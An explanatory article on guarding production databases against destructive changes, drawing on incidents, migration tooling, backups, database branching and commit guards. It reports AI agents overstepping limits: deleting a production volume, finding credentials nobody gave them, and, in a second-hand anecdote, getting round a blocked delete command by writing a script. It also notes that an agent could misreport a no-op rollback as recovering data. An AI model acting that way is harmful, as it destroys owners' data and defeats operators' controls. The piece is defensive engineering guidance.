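After the PocketOS recovery, a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada lost its bookings, customer records and financial records on Railway. DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a command that removes a whole group of tables and everything that depends on them, had deleted the data. docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same kind of recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*.

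The accepted answer was that the two cases differed. In the PocketOS case, the agent had deleted a volume, which Railway has safeguards for. Here the volume was intact, and the database had carried out a valid command from its user. Railway couldn't reverse such a command unless the customer had made backups.

This seems slightly inconsistent with Abdelwahab's description, because an offsite copy from the night before would presumably have contained the missing tables. Perhaps the disaster backups are harder to use than described, or the company reserves them for losses at the company level. The customer accepted the answer but said the PocketOS post had arguably led people to think Railway protects against more than it does. The customer had at least saved the damaged database files before restarting anything, and was trying to reconstruct the data from the change log.

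Other customers found different gaps. muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, had replaced a volume by accident on 7 May and was told that the 48-hour window applies if the old volume was deleted, but not if it was wiped and reused. In August, the customer in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (2026) lost data after a command used the address of the production database instead of a scratch database. A filter that blocks explicit commands to drop a database would not have prevented this, because nobody had issued one. Again, Railway had no automatic copy to offer.

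The differences are easier to see side by side. This table assumes that someone notices the mistake within a day and that the agent can't reach the protection itself:

| Protection | Agent deletes rows or tables | Agent wipes the volume | Agent deletes the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica on another volume | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snapshots on the same volume | Yes | No | No |
| 48-hour soft delete of volumes | No | No | Yes |
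| Daily dump in other storage | Yes, up to the last dump | Yes, up to the last dump | Yes, up to the last dump |
| Base backups and change log in other storage | Yes | Yes, except the last unsent changes | Yes, except the last unsent changes |

Snapshots on the same volume can undo bad changes to the data, and soft delete can restore a deleted volume, but neither helps if the volume is wiped. Railway's documentation recommends dumps in case the volume itself is lost. The problem was known before the PocketOS incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny, who often wiped test volumes, worried about one day wiping production by mistake and losing the backups with it.

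### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the database that held two and a half years of the courses' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata.

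Grigorev manages his servers on Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes infrastructure according to a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of everything it has created. That night he was using a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Without the list, Terraform treated the existing servers as if they didn't exist and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked his agent, Claude Code, to find the duplicates and delete only those.

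While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder over from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed finishing the job with "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. Half an hour earlier, this would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates, but the state file now described production, so the command removed the database, the network and the servers.

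At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because Amazon made a backup every night at 02:00. But when he looked, the backups were missing too. The event log showed a backup from that morning, but its link led nowhere. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he hadn't known that deleting a managed database on Amazon also deletes its associated backups. Amazon's support staff told him the request was clearly to delete everything.

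He had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, before he could open a technical support case. Support answered in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account. Amazon took 24 hours to restore it. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows. If the snapshot was the 02:00 backup, anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would still have been missing.

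Like PocketOS, DataTalks.Club recovered from a copy that the provider happened to hold. The agent had been fairly cautious at one point, when it advised Grigorev to keep the new project separate from the old one, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He now exports a backup every night to S3, a separate storage service, as files that are not part of the database or managed by Terraform. He also moved the state file to S3, so it no longer depends on one laptop. He has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon, and the agent no longer runs Terraform commands. If the exported files had existed in February, he could have started rebuilding the database that night without waiting for Amazon.

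### Keys the agent can't find and copies it can't change

Grigorev kept everything in one Amazon account, though. A program with full rights to that account could still delete both the database and the exported files. He accepts this risk because separate accounts seemed excessive for a project he runs alone. For a company with more to lose, a separate account for backups is a cheap precaution.

The separation has to cover the keys as well as the storage. Information Age reported that when critics told Crane he shouldn't have given the agent access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". A backup in another country offers little protection if the key for deleting it is in a file on the machine where the agent works. The production system can hold a key that only allows adding new copies, while the key for removing old ones stays with a person or on a machine that the agent can't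 reach.

Blocking dangerous commands is a weaker substitute. Grigorev recalls a post about a user who had blocked the usual command for deleting files. When the command was refused, the agent wrote a short Python program that did the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits what happened at PocketOS, where the agent lacked a key and searched for one.

Even with separate keys, someone can make a mistake with the backup system itself. Many storage services therefore let the operator lock copies for a fixed period. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes backup vaults that can be in a different region from the data, with a retention period and a setting to prevent deletion. Grigorev's S3 storage keeps earlier versions of a file when someone deletes or overwrites it. That protects against an ordinary delete command, but an account with enough rights can remove the old versions too.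 Grigorev says anyone with the right access can also switch off deletion protection with a command. That extra step may be enough to stop an accident, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is safe.

A retention lock should protect every backup for a set number of days, rather than protect a set number of recent backups. Suppose a policy keeps the last seven backups, and an agent that has just corrupted a table makes a backup before each attempt to repair it. After seven attempts, every backup from before the corruption is gone, even though the agent never deleted one and was arguably being careful. If the policy instead keeps each backup for 30 days, the extra backups cost money but don't replace the older ones.

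A drawback of locked copies is that they can't be deleted until the lock period ends, even if someone locked the wrong data or a customer asks the company to erase their records. An operator should therefore base the period on how long it usually takes to notice a mistake, rather than pick the longest one available.

### Confirming the copy before the change

A request for a backup can fail. Railway limits manual backups to half the size of the volume, so a user with 60 GB of data on a 100 GB volume has to enlarge the volume before making one. A script that requested a backup of that volume and then deleted the old customer records without checking the reply would delete them without having backed them up.

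Waghmare and Sufi's rule that the capture must be confirmed first deals with this. For the wholesaler, the operator's script, not the agent, might request a dump of the customer table and wait until the backup service reports it complete. The script then checks that the file is in the separate storage, that its row count matches the live table, and that the copy won't expire before the staff are likely to notice a mistake. It gives the agent permission to delete only after these checks pass. If the wholesaler relies on a change log instead, the script checks that the archive has no gap and records the exact time.

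Counting rows is a crude check, and it can mislead if customers are signing up during the dump. But it would catch an empty file or a copy of the wrong table.

This procedure only works for changes that somebody planned. At PocketOS nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent was supposed to be working in staging, so no script would have made a copy first. Scheduled backups cover unplanned actions, which is a reason to keep them even when every planned change has its own backup.

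### Testing the restore

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* and blamed human error. No AI was involved, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. A few days earlier, in October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that an AI agent deleted the edit. According to Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, the newspaper's unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server.

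The case shows how far relying on an untested backup can set a project back, though it isn't evidence about agents. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was that the production company's backup didn't work. The raw footage survived, so the crew could cut the series again, but a premiere planned for 22 November moved to 2027. Neither company has explained how the backup failed. It might have stopped running, missed the folder with the edits or produced files that nobody could open. A trial restore of one finished episode would probably have exposed any of these faults.

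Grigorev now runs such a trial every night. About an hour after Amazon makes its 02:00 backup, a script creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second script counts the rows in one table to check that the database responds. It then stops the new database, so that he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy. If production fails, he has a copy that is at most about a day old and almost ready to use, which saves most of the restore time.

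The check counts one table and has no expected value to compare the count with, so it can't show that this table or any other is complete. A stricter check would compare several tables with figures recorded from the live database when the backup was made. The script also has permission to delete databases, so a mistake in it could be serious. It tests only Amazon's nightly backup, so the exported files in S3 need a separate test. Grigorev partly does this when he turns them into a working database for experiments on his own computer.

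A restore test can also appear to fail when the backup is fine. *PITR restore accepts public connections while still replaying WAL* (2026) describes two point-in-time restores that a Railway customer tried in July 2026. The restored database accepted queries several minutes before it had finished replaying the change log, with no sign that the replay was still running. Its newest row appeared to be about 15 hours too old, and the customer was minutes away from declaring the recovery a failure.

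That mistake causes an afternoon of confusion in a drill, but in a real emergency someone might abandon a good restore and load a much older copy, or start entering new orders into a database that is still being restored. PostgreSQL can report whether it is still in recovery, so a test script should wait for recovery to end before counting anything. The script should also record how long the whole restore took, because 2.8 hours for 2 TB is only an estimate until someone has timed it.

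## When does a down migration bring back the data, and when only the structure?

A down migration reverses a change inside the live database. This can be much quicker than restoring a backup, which takes hours for a 2 TB backup and discards everything written since it was made. But a down migration can only use data the database still contains. If the up migration destroyed data, the down migration usually brings back just the structure, such as an empty column with the old name.

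### How migration tools keep track of changes

Developers keep each database change in a separate migration file, and a tool runs the files in a fixed order so that every copy of the database goes through the same changes. *Active Record Migrations*, a guide to the website-building toolkit Ruby on Rails, describes a typical arrangement. Each file name starts with a timestamp, which sets the order. When a migration succeeds, the tool adds its timestamp to a table in the database so that it can skip that migration on the next run.

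Other tools set the order differently. In Django, a similar toolkit for Python, each file lists the migrations it depends on. Flyway, a migration tool from Redgate, uses version numbers. According to Redgate's *Undo* (2022), Flyway undoes migrations in the reverse of the order it applied them and stops at the first one without an undo script. A single missing script can therefore prevent Flyway from undoing any earlier migrations.

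The migration history table records which scripts have run, but not what data they changed. A tool can therefore list a migration as reversed even though the data it deleted is still missing.

### The condition for an exact inverse

Let *x* be the full state of the database, *f* the up migration and *g* the down migration. An exact reversal requires

*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every state *x* that the database could be in.

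A down migration can bring back the data only if the up migration never turns two different database states into the same one. If two states become the same, the down migration starts from the same database in both cases and can restore at most one of them.

A down migration can bring back the data only if any two databases that differed before the change still differ after it. Adding an empty column meets this condition, and dropping the column returns each database to its earlier state. Renaming a column also meets it. Deleting rows, rounding prices and setting every value to the same thing do not.

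The Rails guide contains an example of the last kind. Its up migration sets every product's price to the word "free", and its down migration replaces "free" with the text "original_price" instead of the original price. The tool would still report this rollback as a success. The example is only meant to show how to run a database command, and the guide advises against changing data in migrations, partly because such changes are hard to roll back.

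Even when an inverse exists, someone has to write it correctly. In an example from Redgate's *Undo migrations*, the up migration adds a car brand called DeLorean, and the undo script deletes every brand with that name. If the table already contained a DeLorean, the up migration adds a second one and the undo script removes both.

### A column that comes back empty

Suppose the wholesaler's agent drops the column of negotiated discounts because it looks unused. One customer had 12% and another had 5%, but the table no longer records either figure. The down migration restores the column's name and type but not its values. The sample code for removing a column works this way in *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a guide from GitLab, which makes software for storing and developing code. The guide warns that dropping a column can't easily be rolled back.

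Django's *Migration Operations* describes removing a column as reversible "apart from any data loss", provided that the column can be empty or has a default value. A default may be worse than an empty column, which is more likely to cause an error that somebody notices. If the discount defaults to zero, the down migration sets every customer's discount to 0%, and the next invoices go out at full price without any error.

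Even the structure may not come back completely. On PostgreSQL, removing a column through Django also deletes any views (saved queries) that depend on it, and adding the column again doesn't recreate them.

To preserve the data, the up migration can copy each customer's number and discount into a separate table before it drops the column. The down migration can then reverse the change exactly by adding the column back and filling it from the copy. *Rollbacks and recovery*, part of the manual for another database tool, Prisma, recommends such a copy whenever someone may still need the data. The copy is in the same database, so it doesn't protect against the loss of the whole database.

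### Two names that become the same text

Merging columns destroys information in a less obvious way. Suppose a migration joins first and last names into one column and then drops the originals:

| First name | Last name | Merged name |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Ann | Lee | Mary Ann Lee |
| Mary | Ann Lee | Mary Ann Lee |

A down migration that splits the name at the first space restores the second customer's name correctly but not the first's, and splitting at the last space does the opposite. No rule based only on the merged name can restore both. Joining the parts with a character that never occurs in names would keep them distinct, but the column would no longer hold an ordinary name.

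Django's *Migrations* uses a similar merge as its example of a migration that changes data. The example has no reverse function, so Django raises an error if anyone tries to reverse it. The migration only fills a new column and leaves the two old ones in place, so nothing is lost at that point, and a down migration would only need to clear the merged column. The data is lost when a later migration drops the old columns.

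### Rows that the old structure can't hold

A down migration that works at first can also stop working correctly once users enter new data. One of the examples in the Rails guide changes a price column from whole numbers to text, and its down migration changes it back. Immediately after the change, every price can be converted back to the same number. But the column now accepts any text, so a salesperson could enter "on request" for one product. The down migration would then either fail or replace that entry with a made-up number.

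People have worked in the database since the migration, so it is no longer in the state *f*(*x*) described above. The wholesaler would want the down migration to give the state that the same work would have produced in the old structure, but the old structure has no way to store "on request".

Dropping a newly added column exactly reverses the change only if nobody has stored data in it. After a week of use, dropping the column deletes a week of entries. Another Rails example adds five initial products, and its down migration deletes all products, including any that staff have added since. SQLServerCentral's *Automating Flyway Undos* treats keeping such new data as a separate problem from restoring deleted data, and one that matters mainly in production. How long a down migration stays safe therefore depends on how soon people write to the changed tables, which may be within seconds on a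 busy system.

### Reversible on paper

When a migration destroys data, its author can make the down migration either raise an error or do nothing. Rails lets the author include an explanation in the error. GitLab's *Migration Style Guide* instead calls for a down migration that does nothing, with a comment on why the change can't be reversed. Django has a built-in option for down migrations that do nothing.

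A down migration that does nothing is practical because one that deliberately fails also blocks the reversal of earlier migrations. But when it does nothing, the tool reports success without restoring the data, and an agent asked to roll back last night's migration could easily tell its operator that the data was recovered. Where agents run reversals, a down migration that fails is probably better.

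### Expand and contract

Most of these losses are avoidable if the old column stays in place while the new one takes over. Programmers call this *expand and contract*, because the database first gains the new structure and only later loses the old one. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) shows how to split a Name column into FirstName and LastName in this way, and Barnett, in *Backward compatible database changes*, gives much the same sequence for the database host PlanetScale. Here is the full sequence, with the comparison and the wait as separate steps:

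| Step | Change | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the new columns, empty | Drop them |
| 2 | Write every new or edited name to both old and new columns | Return to the old program |
| 3 | Backfill, meaning fill the new columns for existing customers | Return to the old program |
| 4 | Compare old and new columns | Nothing to reverse |
| 5 | Read names from the new columns | Read from Name again |
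| 6 | Wait, still writing to both | Read from Name again |
| 7 | Stop writing to Name | Rebuild Name from the new columns first |
| 8 | Drop Name | **Reversal ends here**; only a saved copy brings the column back |

Writing to both the old and new columns has to start before the backfill. Otherwise, if a customer changes their name after the backfill has processed their row, the new columns will still contain the old name.

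Reversing the change stops being easy at step 7, before the column is dropped, which is the step Microsoft calls irreversible. From step 7 on, a customer who changes their surname still has the old one in Name, and a new customer has no Name. Rebuilding Name is simple here because it only means joining the two parts. If the wholesaler were merging two columns into one, reversing the change would mean splitting names like "Mary Ann Lee", which no rule can do reliably.

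So most of the waiting should come before step 7. Barnett suggests deleting the old structure after a few days without problems. That seems short, since damage can take weeks to show up, and Microsoft points out that keeping the old column has very little downside.

The comparison in step 4 is worth doing even for simple changes. Microsoft's sample code for writing to both the old and new columns builds Name from the stored first and last names before updating them. As printed, the code would leave the previous name in Name after every edit, so returning to the old program would bring back outdated names. Joining the new columns and comparing the result with Name would reveal the error.

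But the same comparison can't detect a bad split. Microsoft's backfill splits each name at the first space, so "Mary Ann Lee" becomes "Mary" and "Ann Lee". Joining them restores "Mary Ann Lee", so the comparison passes whether the customer's first name is "Mary" or "Mary Ann". Microsoft acknowledges that real names are messy and that the conversion needs its own validation. In practice, somebody would have to look at the names with three or more words.

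Expand and contract also can't protect data that only the new structure can hold. If a new table allows several delivery addresses per customer and the old column holds one, the program can't write a second address to both. The operator can keep customers from adding a second address until the wait is over. Once a customer saves one, rolling back to the old structure will lose it, even if the old column still exists.

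When nothing replaces the old column, the sequence is shorter. At GitLab, the program stops using the column in the first release, a migration drops it in the second, and developers remove the leftover code in the third. Barnett suggests renaming a column that may still be in use before deleting it, so that any program still using it fails with an error but the data survives. Microsoft advises against the similar method of removing permission to read the old column, because that finds forgotten users by causing an outage. It prefers to look for them in query logs and other records, though it admits that none of these is complete. A month of logs wouldn't show a report that runs once a year, for example. Renaming the column after checking the logs seems a reasonable compromise, because someone can rename it back in seconds.

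### When a migration stops halfway

If the up migration fails partway, the outcome depends on the database. PostgreSQL and SQLite can run a whole migration as one transaction, so a failure undoes all of it. MySQL and Oracle can't do this for structural changes. Django's manual warns MySQL users that they will have to undo a failed migration's changes by hand before trying again.

A down migration is little help when a migration fails partway, because its author wrote it for a migration that finished. In an example from Redgate, a migration creates a table of cars, adds a driving-licence column to the table of owners, and then adds the DeLorean brand. Suppose it fails at the second step on MySQL. The undo script works backwards, so it first deletes any DeLorean brand, which the migration never added but which may have been there before. If it was, the undo leaves the database further from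 its original state. The script then tries to drop the driving-licence column, finds none and stops with an error, leaving the new table of cars in place.

A migration with ten statements can fail at any of them, leaving zero to nine completed, but the undo script fits only the case where all ten succeeded. Redgate's *Dealing with Failed SQL Migrations in MariaDB or MySQL* warns of this problem in general terms and recommends an undo script that works from any point of failure by checking whether each change exists before reversing it. Putting one structural change in each migration also helps, because it leaves fewer partial states to handle.

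PostgreSQL users are not entirely safe either, because some commands, such as building an index without blocking other users, can't run inside a transaction. GitLab asks its developers to put these commands in separate migrations.

Atlas' *Down Migrations* describes a tool that inspects the current database and works out the steps back to the earlier structure, even after a partial failure. By default, it also checks that those steps won't delete data. It handles leftover tables and columns better than a script written in advance, but it can't recover lost values by inspecting the structure.

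### The up-down-up test

Before a migration reaches production, its author can run it up, down and up again on a test database. The second "up" finds leftovers, such as a table that the down migration did not remove, because creating the table again fails. GitLab's *Reversible migration helper* automates a similar check. The developer writes down what should be true before and after the migration. The helper checks the "before" conditions, runs the up migration, checks the "after" conditions, runs the down migration and checks the "before" conditions again.

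This test catches down migrations that don't run, but it can miss nearly every failure described above. If the discount column in the test database is empty, dropping it and adding it again changes nothing, and the test passes. GitLab's helper can compare data, but only the data the developer thought to include. The test also doesn't cover rows written between the up and the down, or a migration that fails halfway.

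Ordinary test data also tends to lack the unusual values that expose faults. Suppose 2% of the wholesaler's customers have a first name of two words, and the down migration splits names at the first space. With 20 randomly chosen customers, there is a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance that the test includes none of these names and misses the fault. With 200, the chance falls to about 2%. Deliberately including one customer with a first name like "Mary Ann" exposes the fault every time.

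A stricter version of the test would go like this:

1. Fill the tables with awkward values, including both Mary Ann Lees, empty fields and very long text.
2. Save a full copy of every row.
3. Run the up migration.
4. Add and edit some rows, as users would.
5. Run the down migration.
6. Compare the untouched rows with the saved copy, and check what happened to the others.
7. Run the up migration again.

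Without step 4, this directly tests the inverse condition, but only for the states someone put into the database. Step 4 shows how reversing the migration would affect work done after it.

### Reverse the change or write a new one?

Developers disagree about whether down migrations are worth writing. GitLab's guide requires one for every migration, so that a downgrade is possible if a release has a bug or a security flaw. But according to the same guide, GitLab doesn't use them in its own production systems. When something goes wrong there, its engineers write another migration to correct the problem. GitLab advises customers who run the software themselves to restore the backup they made before upgrading. Down migrations mostly help its developers switch between versions on their own computers.

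One argument against down migrations is that hardly anyone uses them in an emergency. Atlas (2024) published an account by a developer who had worked on projects with thousands of down migrations and had never run one on a real system. The company also says it interviewed "countless" engineers and found only one team that routinely ran them in production, and that team wasn't happy with the results. Atlas sells an alternative and doesn't say how it chose the engineers, so this is weak evidence, but it fits GitLab's practice. freek.dev's *Why I don't use down migrations* adds that down migrations are probably the least tested code in most applications built with Laravel, another web toolkit, and that they give false comfort.

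The opponents prefer a *corrective migration*, a new up migration that repairs the damage. Its author knows what went wrong and what data people have written since, and can keep the parts of the change that worked. But its author has to write it under pressure, while the author of a down migration had time to think. The inverse condition also applies to corrective migrations. Prisma's manual shows one that drops a recently added display name column, which would delete every display name that users had entered.

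Suppose the wholesaler merged its name columns on Monday, dropped the old ones and found on Thursday that its letters address people wrongly. A down migration would have to guess how to split the merged name for all 12,000 customers. A corrective migration could add the old columns again and fill them from Monday's backup for the 11,900 customers whose merged name hasn't changed, leaving 100 new or renamed customers for the staff to check. It would not affect orders placed since Monday's backup.

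Writing a down migration for every change therefore seems sensible, if only because it makes the author work out what the change destroys. In production, though, an operator should run it only if it restores the data as well as the structure and nobody has written to the affected tables since the change. Otherwise, a corrective migration and a saved copy of the old data are safer. This matters more with an agent, which may treat the down migration as a harmless undo even when the script drops a column full of new entries.

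### Prisma's redesign

The makers of Prisma have changed their tool because of mistakes like these. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) gives the company's own account. Prisma used to have a reset command, meant for development, that wiped the whole database. Older versions suggested it whenever the database was in a state the tool couldn't handle. According to Madden, people followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents did too. He blames the tools more than the agents, which is a significant admission about Prisma's own product but also supports the case for the new version.

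Madden describes a second hazard in older versions of the tool, which planned a migration by replaying all the earlier ones in a scratch database. The tool erased this database at the start of each run, so if someone had entered a real database's address as the scratch database's, planning a migration erased the real database.

Prisma 8 has neither the reset command nor the scratch database. It also adds several checks:

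- Each database stores a marker of its current version, and a migration refuses to run unless the marker matches its starting point.
- Each operation can check the database before and after it runs, for example to confirm that a column doesn't exist yet and then that it does.
- The plan labels every operation that destroys data.

Madden claims that the marker stops a migration from running on the wrong database, but as he describes it, this works only if the two databases are at different versions. If staging and production are both at version 12, a migration from 12 to 13 will run on either, so the check wouldn't stop an agent connected to production by mistake.

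The labels also help only if somebody reads them. According to Prisma's manual, the command that applies migrations runs destructive operations without asking for confirmation. Prisma 8 has no down migrations either, so undoing a change means planning another migration, and that too requires saving the data first.

Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly and running any command. The company plans a service that would run migrations for the agent, so the agent would never need the password. The service could also make a backup immediately before running them. Madden gives no figures on whether the redesign has reduced data loss.

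## What does rehearsing a change on a copy show, and what does it miss?

Operators can rehearse most risky changes on a copy first, as they do for migrations with the up-down-up test. In the formula for expected cost, a rehearsal lowers *p*, the chance that a change is bad, because someone can correct a mistake before it reaches production. The benefit depends on how much of the change actually runs and how closely the copy resembles production.

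### Four ways to rehearse

A *dry run* works out what a command would change without changing it. The wholesaler's script could count the customers who meet the agent's condition before deleting any. If it finds 5,000 out of 12,000, an owner who expected a few hundred will probably ask why. A stricter dry run deletes the rows inside a transaction and then cancels the transaction, which also tests whether the database accepts the command. This locks the rows until the transaction is cancelled, and if the tool commits every command automatically, like the one Waghmare and Sufi tested, the deletion can't be cancelled. A script's dry-run option also covers only the steps its author remembered, and any step that ignores the option changes the live system.

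A *change plan* lists the steps a tool intends to take, so that a person or another program can review them. Prisma's *Applying a migration* gives three commands. The first checks whether anyone has edited or deleted migration files, the second lists the migrations that would run on production, and the third runs them. This list can reveal an unexpected migration, but not how many rows a migration will delete. A plan can also be based on outdated information, such as the old state file at DataTalks.Club.

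A staging environment runs the whole change along with the programs that use the database. This catches crashes and broken pages, but staging often holds invented data. If its 200 test customers all log in through the website, the agent's deletion will work there even if it would harm real customers who log in another way.

A *database branch* is a writable copy of a database that shares most of its data with the original. On a branch, the agent's deletion runs on a copy of the wholesaler's real customer records. A query for deleted customers who ordered in the past year would find the telephone customers.

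| Rehearsal | What really runs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Selecting what to change, sometimes the change itself in a cancelled transaction | How many rows or files the change affects |
| Change plan | Comparing the current state with the intended one | Which steps the tool will take, and in what order |
| Staging environment | The whole change, usually on other data | Errors in the change and in programs that depend on it |
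| Database branch | The database part of the change, on real data | Exactly which rows end up different |

Someone still has to check the result. If an agent rehearses a deletion, sees no error and goes ahead, it has confirmed only that the command works. The operator needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent's judgment of which customers are "inactive", such as whether the customers left in the copy account for all of last year's sales.

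### How a branch shares data with the original

Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BRANCHBENCH*, define a branch as a named, isolated database state that can change independently of its parent while sharing as much unchanged data as possible. Most systems achieve this through *copy-on-write*, which means they copy data only when someone changes it:

1. The system records a point in the parent database's history and gives the branch a name. It copies no rows.
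2. When the agent reads a row that nobody has changed since, it gets the parent's stored version.
3. When the agent changes a row, the system writes the new version to storage that only the branch uses. Later changes in the parent stay out of the branch in the same way.
4. The staff run their checks on the branch. Some systems can also list every row that differs from the parent.
5. Someone either *merges* the branch, which applies its changes to the parent, or drops it, which leaves the parent as it was.

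A branch is therefore much like a snapshot that accepts changes, and it takes about as little time and storage to make. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) branched a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds, using about 300 KB of extra storage. A full copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB. After they changed 1,000 rows, their system listed the differences in 0.19 seconds, while an ordinary query comparing the two tables took more than five minutes. Most of the team works for MatrixOrigin, which makes the database they used.

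### Can branching keep up with agents?

Agents seem to use copies far more than people do. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that at Neon, a database host that offers branching, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people. They give no counts and don't say whether these are totals or rates per user, so the figures are better evidence that agents use branches and rollbacks more than of how much more. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that agents create 60% of the new databases at Supabase, another host, but many of those are presumably new projects rather than rehearsals.

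Ang and colleagues built BranchBench to test whether databases can handle this. Each step of the benchmark creates a branch, changes its structure or data, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The steps make up five workloads: developing software, tracking down the transaction that caused a failure, cleaning data, searching through a tree of possible decisions, and simulating 1,000 random futures. No system finished all five within the limit of two hours each. These are the steps that the two most capable systems completed:

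| Workload | Steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon and Dolt failed for opposite reasons. Neon starts a separate server for each branch, which keeps queries fast but makes branches slow to create, and its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. Dolt creates a branch almost instantly on one shared server, but as branches and changes accumulated, its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. Some other failures had little to do with design, such as Xata disabling the team's access during the tests.

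Gou and colleagues later ran the same five workloads on their own database. Theirs finished four of them 8.4 to 18.5 times faster than DoltDB, a version of Dolt. It also completed the simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, while DoltDB didn't finish it in two hours. This suggests that the failures in BranchBench came from particular database designs rather than from branching itself.

The size of the advantage is less certain, since a vendor measured it on its own product. The settings also differed. Gou and colleagues used five agents with 20 steps each for the first four workloads, so their tree search had 100 steps instead of 1,000. DoltDB also finished that search, in about seven minutes. Gou and colleagues didn't test Neon.

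These limits matter little to an operator who wants to rehearse one deletion. Neon completed the workload that needed only ten branches, one after another. The limits matter when an agent tries hundreds of alternatives, or when a company has hundreds of agents that each rehearse every change.

### What the copy leaves out

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a coding agent's work on eight database incidents at a company that sends marketing messages. The agent could read all the code and reproduce any failure that required only a single program and a local database. Three incidents were of that kind, and the agent diagnosed them correctly on the first try, although its fix for one only treated the symptom. The other five depended on several processes running at once, and in all five the agent first settled on a wrong explanation or a fix that failed.

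In one of these cases, a process read a batch of rows, and a second process deleted some of them before the first could update them. The update then matched no row, and the whole run stopped before sending a message. The same code would have passed a rehearsal on a copy with one user, because there would have been no second process. Pinto also found that the company's test environment ran an older version than production and lacked the real connections to outside systems. In production, calls to those systems left transactions open and holding locks.

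Pinto studied diagnosis, not rehearsal, and was both the engineer directing the agent and the only person who classified its mistakes. In four of the five cases, the agent had also made an avoidable reasoning error. But the main point still applies to rehearsal, because a failure that appears only under production's load won't appear on a quiet copy. A migration that locks the customer table for 20 seconds looks harmless on a branch nobody else is using, but in production it could hold up every order for that long.

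Pinto proposes recording production traffic and replaying it on a copy as one remedy. The wholesaler could replay a busy morning's orders on a branch while the migration runs there. The replay has to send emails and payments to a dummy service, or the rehearsal will email real customers. A dummy mail server that stores messages without sending them would have helped the wholesaler by collecting thousands of account closure notices, but only if someone knew about the overnight email job and included it in the rehearsal. On a branch of the database alone, the job never runs, so the deletion seems to have no outside effect.

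Other parts of the agent's environment can also fail to match the branch. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose Python program has loaded a description of the database's tables into memory. If the agent switches to a branch with different tables, the program keeps using the old description. If the agent copies only the program, both copies write to the same database. The team has built a tool that saves files and memory together, but it can't branch an outside company's service. For such services, the team suggests asking the provider for a versioned interface or imitating the service.

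### When the live data changes after the rehearsal

Suppose the branch exposes the wholesaler's mistake. The operator now defines an inactive customer as one who has neither logged in nor ordered for three years, and the list shrinks to 1,000 names. The staff review it on Monday, and the deletion runs on Wednesday. If one in 200 of these customers orders each day, about ten of them will no longer belong on the list by Wednesday.

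A *commit guard* is a check that takes place at the moment the database applies a change. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three kinds:

- A global guard refuses the change if anything in the system has changed since the agent last read it.
- A version guard refuses it if the affected row has changed. Each row has a number that goes up with every edit, so the command becomes "delete customer 812 if the row is still at version 17".
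- A condition guard checks again whether the reasons for the change still hold, as in "delete customer 812 if there has still been no login for three years".

They tested the guards on PostgreSQL with sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a stored item. In most trials a second program altered the data just before the agent's write, either harmlessly or in a way that made the action wrong. Without a guard, every write that followed a dangerous change went through. Checking the data first and writing in a separate step did no better, because the second program acted between the two steps. All three guards stopped every danger that the written conditions covered, but they differed in other ways:

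| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unforeseen dangers it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Version | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Condition | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The version guard blocks the deletion of customer 812 because a colleague corrected a postcode, which is inconvenient but safe. The condition guard ignores the postcode change, but it also ignores any change its author didn't think to check for. The version guard seems the better default for deletions, where a blocked attempt takes someone a minute to deal with, but it would block too much on busy data. In a test with sixteen programs constantly writing, most of them harmlessly, the agent safely completed only 33.5% of its attempts with the version guard, compared with 77.8% with the condition guard.

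All three guards missed two of the five unforeseen dangers because the change was in a different table. The wholesaler has this problem too, since a new order adds a row to the orders table and may leave the customer's row untouched. Zheng and colleagues examined one such case, in which an agent deletes an item while another program starts to use it. Adding a check of the second table stopped the deletion if the other program had already finished. If the two overlapped, the deletion went through in all 100 trials. Making both programs take the same lock before they start stopped every unsafe deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

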